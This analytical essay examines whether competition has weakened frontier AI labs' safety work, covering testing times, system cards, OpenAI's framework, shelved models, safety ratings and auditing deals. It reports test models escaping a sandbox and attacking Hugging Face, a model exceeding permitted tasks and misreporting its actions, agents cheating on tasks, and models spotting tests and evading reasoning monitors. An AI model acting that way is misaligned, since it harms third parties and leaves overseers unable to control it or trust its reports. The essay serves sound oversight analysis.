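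Many outlets repeated the story, including City AM in *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* and Chivers (2025) in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, but all relied on the Financial Times. Better support comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for OpenAI and other companies. METR received an early version of GPT-4.5 a week before its release in February 2025. It said it had tested o3 in "a relatively short time", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

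This is some of the best evidence that competition reduced safety work, because it compares earlier and later testing times and includes a reason for the change from people who did the tests. It covers one company up to the spring of 2025, and nobody seems to have published comparable testing times for later models.

### Late system cards

A system card, or model card, is a report that a company publishes with a model, describing its abilities, tests and risks. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model card about three weeks later. Google explained the delay by saying this version was only an experiment, though the public could already use it. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its card in August.

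A late card means that people used the model for weeks before outsiders could check what the company had tested, but it does not show that the company skipped the tests. Competition could explain the delays, since only the launch earns money, but neither company has given that reason.

### What OpenAI may do if a rival is careless

OpenAI wrote competition into its rules. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI considers what it would do if another developer released a model with "High" or "Critical" abilities and weaker safeguards. A model rated High might help a beginner make a known biological weapon. One rated Critical might break into well-defended computer systems without human help. If OpenAI could rigorously confirm such a release, it could lower its own safeguards in that area, on three conditions:

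- It judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.
- It says publicly that it is making the change.
- It stays more protective than the other developer and shares information to prove it.

The reasoning is that if criminals can already get help with a weapon from an unprotected model, refusing them the same help elsewhere prevents little harm. This reasoning works less well for accidents, because a rival's model escaping human control does not make it any safer for OpenAI's model to escape.

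The third condition is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom", but it may only slow one. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a rival releases a similar model with safeguards rated 3. OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be more careful than the rival. A third company that also started at 8 and had the same rule could then do the same. Both would have met the third condition while halving their protection. Only the first condition could prevent this, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition.

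OpenAI does not seem to have announced any use of the clause, so it is evidence only of what competition might do to safeguards. Anthropic's policy had a similar footnote before its revision in February 2026. OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), so its clause may not last either.

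### The July 2026 incident

That rewrite followed a serious failure. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had left a closed test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, where they copied private code. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that criticised OpenAI's conversion into a more conventional company, has assembled a timeline, largely from what OpenAI disclosed:

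| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | AI agents that should have been working separately begin to exchange messages. A team at OpenAI notices but does not understand what it means. |
| 27 June | Staff connect suspicious activity with the tests but advise that stopping them is not required. |
| 4 July | The agents crash an internal server. |
| 7 July | OpenAI, having patched the server, resumes the tests. |
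| Later in July | The agents attack Hugging Face over a weekend. OpenAI takes a week to realise that its own models are responsible, and does so only after Hugging Face has made the attack public. |

OpenAI had programs that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. These might have helped, but by OpenAI's own account they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". Staff also saw warning signs at least three times and let the tests continue or restarted them. A count of safety staff or a safety budget would not have revealed either problem.

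OpenAI concluded in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it should not depend on a closed environment alone. It now trains its most capable models without live internet access and monitors them in most of the settings where people use them. Even so, on 20 September a configuration fault gave a model in training limited internet access. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that the company stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI has since built a control that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

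There is little reason to blame the attack on two changes in OpenAI's safety organisation that happened around the same time. The disputed change to the Preparedness team came at the end of July, Constantin reports, which is too late to have caused the attack. Johannes Heidecke's departure as head of safety systems became public days before the attack, but the agents had begun exchanging messages two months earlier. Anthropic and Meta have also reported models escaping from tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), and neither company had been through OpenAI's reorganisation.

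None of this rules out a connection. Earlier reorganisations could have left nobody clearly responsible for monitoring these tests, or haste might have led the company both to reorganise its safety staff and to overlook warnings. An investigator would need to find out who decided to run the tests without monitors, who advised against stopping in June, and whether someone else would have been responsible for either decision a year earlier.

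OpenAI also acknowledged several other incidents only after outsiders had reported them, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. In September the company began publishing regular reports on unexpected behaviour by its models. An increase in reports of such behaviour in late 2026 may therefore reflect more disclosure as well as more incidents.

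### Models that OpenAI held back

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had Critical hacking abilities. It expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios's *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which gave the attack on Hugging Face and Astra's abilities as reasons for strengthening safeguards. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported that OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold.

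The largest run restarted on 28 August. In early September OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, first to a limited set of organisations, and kept its strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI was improvising. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified the safeguards such a model needs. It had promised to specify them before any model reached that level, but it rated Astra Critical and restarted its largest run without having updated the framework. OpenAI did delay and add safeguards, but it decided what would be enough while it had a finished model waiting, when a company has the most reason to set a low standard.

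On 28 September, a day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was due in October, for use in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. In tests, it went beyond the tasks it was permitted to do and did not always report its actions accurately (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations (Free Press Journal, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

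This is strong evidence against the idea that OpenAI will release anything to stay ahead. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI puts safety before profit, because safety and profit partly favored the same decision in this case. A business does not want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports its work, and OpenAI was under close scrutiny after the summer's incidents. A harder test would be a model that customers loved but that might also help someone make a pathogen. The delay to GPT-6 Astra comes closer to that test, since companies will pay for skill at finding security flaws.

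By November OpenAI was saying that its stricter requirements "slow the pace of model releases", though it did not say by how much. GPT-6.2 Astra came out that month. According to its system card, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. That resembles one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1, although the newer fault may have been milder.

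OpenAI's board has delayed models too. Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's safety and security committee, testified in the Musk trial that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. He said nobody had objected. He did not say which models were delayed or for how long, so outsiders can't tell whether the delays involved serious faults.

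According to the Greek site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI says that stopping training put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it acted without knowing whether other labs had comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks and said the delay was unrelated to any incident. Competition evidently does not prevent every delay, but it may make delays shorter or less frequent than safety staff would like.

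### How outsiders grade the companies

The best-known ratings come from the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that organised the 2023 pause letter. The summer 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute gathered public documents and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in each area against an absolute standard, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0, a C 2.0 and an F 0.

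| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
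| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Small differences in score can change a company's letter grade. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the winter 2025 edition to a C, but its score of 2.28 is only 0.02 below 2.3, the value of a C+. The institute keeps the individual experts' grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

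The index gives some support to the claim that companies have retreated on safety. The experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Axios reported this finding under the headline *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The experts saw no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team or a procedure linking dangerous test results to release decisions. They also want OpenAI to stop its executives from overriding its Safety Advisory Group.

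But a grade describes a company's practices at one time, so a low one does not by itself show that those practices have got worse. The Future of Life Institute also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the grades do not reflect the attack on Hugging Face or the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. The experts are independent, but the institute campaigns on AI risk and says it wants the index to put reputational pressure on companies.

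The only three companies to avoid an F for existential safety also have the three best grades for current harms. If work on existential safety distracted companies from current harms, those that did better on one should tend to do worse on the other. But the comparison covers only nine companies, and the same experts graded both areas, so an expert who admires a company's openness might grade it higher on everything.

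### Why a well-behaved model is not a budget

Other outsiders test the models themselves. In early December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often AI agents cheated on tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest rates were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

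These rates are a poor guide to how much each company cares about safety. Two of Google's models are nearly 55 percentage points apart, and a company's safety budget can't explain a difference between its own products unless it spent the money unevenly across them. OpenAI's record also varies. In June 2026, METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. The two organisations use different tests, so their rates are not comparable, but OpenAI is unlikely to have gone from neglecting safety to leading the industry in under six months.

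METR also believes the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats. One company might cut its cheating rate cheaply by correcting a fault in how it rewards a model during training, while another that spends far more on protecting its servers or studying future systems might see no change. The public figures also leave out models that a company decided not to release, such as GPT-6.1 Astra. That is fine for customers, who only want to know about models they can use, but it makes the figures a poor guide to everything a company builds.

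A low rate of misbehaviour may not mean that a model is honest. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the programs that read its reasoning. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. METR said that if later models misbehaved much less, it might worry that they had learned to avoid detection.

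### Auditors by the end of the year

In late September 2026 six companies signed a voluntary agreement with the White House: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. They promised to monitor what their models can do and whether the models follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire the outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start work before the standards they will audit against are set.

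The deadline could matter most at xAI, if the index's experts were right that it has no real safety team. Other companies could meet the first requirement by giving existing staff new titles. The value of the second depends on what the auditors are allowed to see and publish. Evaluators told NPR that the companies have much more power than the people assessing them, and that there are possible conflicts of interest. For example, OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the text of METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it changed none of its conclusions, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

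OpenAI has already gone further than a single evaluation by signing agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will place six people inside the company for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo can publish findings that OpenAI dislikes, but it can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

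thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the choice of organisations but complains that the terms fall short of Sam Altman's promise in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. The restriction on conversations could be important. Files and test results may show that a model passed, but an auditor who wants to know whether a launch date overruled a safety objection will probably have to ask the people who were there.
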